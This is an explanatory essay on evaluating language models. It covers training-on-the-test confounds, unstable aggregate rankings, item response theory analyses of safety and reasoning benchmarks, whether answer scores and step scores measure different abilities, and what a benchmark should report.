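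All the models in the ImageNot test learned from the same data, unlike today's language models. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, point out that developers increasingly use what they know about a test's tasks when they train a model. The model need not see the test questions, so this isn't cheating, but a weaker model can rank higher because it had more practice on those tasks.

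Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to remove this advantage by giving every model the same training for a benchmark before testing it. Across 61 models and 24 benchmarks, rankings that had contradicted each other became much more consistent. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar result with a method that needs no separate training data. Rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematics problems, disagreed at first but agreed much better after every model had adapted to the task. The adjusted rankings show what models could do after adapting to a task, so a client who will use a model without adapting it needs the unadjusted result.

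Differences in training also complicate comparisons between answer scores and step scores. If one developer trains mainly on short answers and another on graded proofs, the proof-trained model may get higher step scores because it has learned to write solutions the way graders expect. Training both models equally on writing full solutions would show how much of that lead remains.

Hardt also warns about rankings that combine many tasks, because adding weak models can change the order at the top. Suppose a benchmark averages each model's rank over three tasks. Model A beats Model B on two tasks and loses on the third, so A averages 1.33 and B averages 1.67. Now add two weak models that come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, an average of 2, while B stays at 1.67, so B now leads even though neither A nor B has changed. A benchmark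 that averages a model's rank on answers with its rank on steps has the same weakness.

When a model judge scores reasoning steps, statistical methods can use a small number of human labels to correct its bias. But according to Hardt's essay, when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best such method is worth no more than doubling the number of human labels. A benchmark that needs 400 expert readings to reach its target precision would still need at least 200 with such a judge.

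Even stable rankings would not be enough for every purpose. A business choosing which model to try can use a ranking, but one that wants to send out reports unchecked has to know how often they are wrong. Koyejo distinguishes these uses by who bears the consequences of a mistake. A developer misled by a score may waste a round of training, whereas wrongly certifying a model on the basis of its score can harm people who had no part in the test.

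### Do answer scores and step scores measure different things?

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, infers abilities from the pattern of right and wrong responses to individual questions, or items. In the version that *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) uses, the probability that a model gets an item right is

P = σ(aθ + d), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the item is, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. For an item with d = −1 and a = 2, a model of average ability (θ = 0) has a 27% chance of answering correctly, and a model with θ = 1 has a 73% chance. If a were only 0.5, the stronger model's chance would be 38%, so the item would be much less useful for measuring ability. When two abilities matter, aθ becomes a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂, and the analysis estimates how much each item depends on each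 ability.

In *BenchMIRT*, the research institute Ai2 applied the two-ability approach to results from 100 models on more than 34,000 questions. The questions came from six benchmarks of general reasoning and ten of safety, but the analysis did not use these labels. Ai2 still found two main dimensions that matched safety and general reasoning, and found the same two each time it repeated the analysis.

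Some benchmarks turned out to measure something other than what their labels suggest. Scores on BBQ, which tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, were much more closely related to general reasoning than to safety. A model can fail its question about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, for example, by losing track of who did what. WildJailbreak contains both harmful requests and harmless ones that test for needless refusals. Scores on the harmful requests were more closely related to safety, and scores on the harmless ones to general reasoning. Averaging over all the requests hides this difference.

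The same kind of analysis could test whether answer scores and step scores measure different abilities, though Ai2 didn't do this. Each problem would supply two items, one for the answer and one for the steps. The analyst would compare a statistical model with a single ability against one with separate answer and step abilities, which may be correlated. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) gives a good reason to fix this structure in advance. If the analyst derives the dimensions from the data and names them afterwards, there is no hypothesis to test.

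Scoring the steps and the final answer from the same response will make the two abilities look more closely related than they are, because one slip in the shop problem can spoil both a step and the answer. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* assumes that no item depends on more than one ability, and an answer that requires sound steps could easily violate that assumption. It would be safer to split the problems at random, score only answers on one half and only steps on the other, and compare the results across models.

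A simple version needs only a correlation. Suppose the two scores correlate at 0.81 across 60 models, and each has a reliability of 0.9, meaning that it would correlate at 0.9 with a second test of the same kind. Random error makes the observed correlation too low, and the standard correction gives

0.81 / √(0.9 × 0.9) = 0.90

A corrected value close to 1 would suggest that answer scores and step scores rank models in nearly the same way, but it would not show that the scores are interchangeable. If every model's share of sound solutions were exactly 20 percentage points below its answer accuracy, the correlation would be perfect, but answer accuracy would still overstate how often each model writes sound solutions.

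A lower value would also need explaining. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a safety benchmark, found that one dimension was too few but could not identify what the others represented. With step scores, an extra dimension might be sound reasoning, long-windedness or a style that the judge likes. Repeating the analysis with a different judge would help to tell these apart. The result would apply only to the models in the sample, and five or ten models are too few for the analysis.

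### Matching the claim to the evidence

| Claim about a model | What final answers contribute | What written steps contribute | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It solves these problems" | Most of the evidence | A way to find errors in the key | New problems and answers that are hard to guess |
| "It writes sound solutions" | A quick way to find failures | The main evidence, once someone has graded them | A measured error rate for the grader |
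| "It reasons by this method" | Evidence against particular shortcuts | A description of a possible method | Tests that change the steps or the facts |
| "It will do well on new analysis tasks" | A possible predictor | Another possible predictor | Results on tasks of a different kind |

The claim about method is the hardest to support. Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a search in which each step, and the decision to stop, depends on what the solver has found so far. Many questions in reasoning benchmarks don't require such a search. In one, the model must choose where Sammy might go to be "where the people were", and it can pick the right option, "populated areas", by association. A correct answer to that question is no evidence of reasoning, and a written explanation would add little.

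Final answers can still rule out some methods, such as the average-price shortcut, which fails whenever the shop's two batches differ in size. Written steps describe a method the model might have used instead, and the faithfulness tests described earlier can show whether its answer depends on those steps. Making this claim therefore requires all three kinds of evidence.

A benchmark's makers can test directly whether a score predicts performance on new tasks. They could collect answer scores and step scores for 40 models on the shop problems, then have experts rate the same models' reports on real company accounts. Suppose answer scores alone explain 60% of the variation in the experts' ratings. If adding step scores raises this to 75%, they add useful information. If it rises only to 61%, step scoring isn't worth doing for this purpose, although it may still be useful for finding errors.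 With 40 models, even a gain of several points could be due to chance, so the makers should check it on models they did not use in the first calculation. Few benchmarks come with such evidence. In Bean and colleagues' review, 31.2% of benchmarks included any comparison with a more realistic setting.

### What to report

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* explains that choices at every stage of a test, from the prompt onward, can change the result and make two scores hard to compare. A benchmark that asks for written steps involves more of these choices than one that collects only answers. The table shows what the makers of such a benchmark should publish, using the earlier example of 1,000 responses with 900 correct answers, of which experts read 100. The table's other details are invented.

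| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact prompt | The full text, including the request for a worked solution and any template |
| Reasoning setting | High effort, with a limit of 32,000 tokens |
| Text graded | The written solution, not the reasoning trace or a summary of it |
| Grader error | Two experts read 30 of the 100 sampled solutions and agreed on 27 |
| Empty responses | 14 of 1,000, counted as wrong; accuracy without them is 91.3% |
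| Answer score | 90% correct (95% interval 88% to 92%) |
| Step score | 72% correct and sound (95% interval 65% to 79%) |

The intervals alone would set the benchmark apart, since only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. But the intervals cover only sampling error. The experts disagreed on 3 of the 30 solutions, which is a reason to treat the 72% as less certain than its interval suggests.

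Benchmarks should report answer and step scores separately because a reader can't recover them from a combined figure. With equal weights, a model with 90% correct answers and 50% sound solutions gets the same 70% as a model with 72% correct answers and 68% sound solutions. Someone who plans to check every report might prefer the first model because more of its answers are correct, but the second is the better choice for a client who needs to rely on the written reasoning.
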